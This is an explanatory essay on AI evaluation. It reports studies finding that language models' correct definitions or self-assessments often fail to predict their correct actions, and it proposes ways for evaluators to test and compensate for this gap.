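A correct definition is weak evidence that a model will apply a concept correctly. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested two small OpenAI models on problems about where competing sellers should position themselves in a market. The published rates imply that GPT-4.1-mini described the correct strategy in 37 of 135 cases and carried it out in only one. GPT-5-mini seems to have acted correctly in 8 of the 36 cases where its description was right and in 12 of the other 99, so it did somewhat better after a correct description but still usually acted wrongly.

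The paper also says that GPT-5-mini closed the gap in one condition, because it described the correct strategy as often as it carried it out, each in 7 of 27 cases. But the paper's own table implies that four of the seven correct descriptions went with a wrong action. Evaluators should therefore match each definition to its uses, and compare how often a model succeeds after a right definition and after a wrong one. We can't learn much about this from the potemkin benchmark, since the models got nearly every definition right. The inference is safe for a given kind of task only if correct uses nearly always follow correct definitions, including on unfamiliar cases.

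It is also unsafe to infer that a machine can define a concept because it uses the concept correctly, as GPT-3's false descriptions of rules it followed perfectly suggested. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) reports mismatches in both directions. When language models chose settings to make a computer program run faster, their actions succeeded more often than their explanations, by 31 percentage points. When they chose settings for training a neural network, their explanations did better, by 30 points. Chacón Sartori links the difference to how much of the underlying causes the models could observe, but with only two kinds of task, we can't rule out other reasons.

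Evaluators can test whether a model's stated rule predicts its answers on inputs where similar rules give different answers, as Sherburn and colleagues did. Even if it does, the model may not be using that rule. Chacón Sartori thinks a model understands only if its explanation is coherent, matches what happens, and is the basis for its action. One could test the last condition by giving the model a new definition, say of a rhyme scheme that nobody uses, and checking whether the lines it writes change to fit.

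A model that can find faults in its own work may not avoid them. *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well models know their own abilities, found that even models that were better than chance at assessing themselves failed to act on that knowledge in 56.2 per cent of cases in their weak subjects. Giving them the information in the prompt wasn't enough. An external rule that used each model's measured scores to decide which tasks to withhold from it reduced failures by 76 per cent. In one comparison, the rule eliminated failures in weak subjects, but it withheld an average of 48.4 per cent of tasks, so much of the benefit came from not letting the models try.

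A model's self-criticism can still make its output safer to use if something outside the model acts on that criticism. If the model rejects most bad rhymes and accepts most good ones, a program can have it write several versions of a line and keep only those it accepts. Evaluators then need to check the accepted lines against an independent answer key and include the kinds of line on which the model usually fails. The model may never write a version it accepts for some of these lines, and the program should leave those blank.
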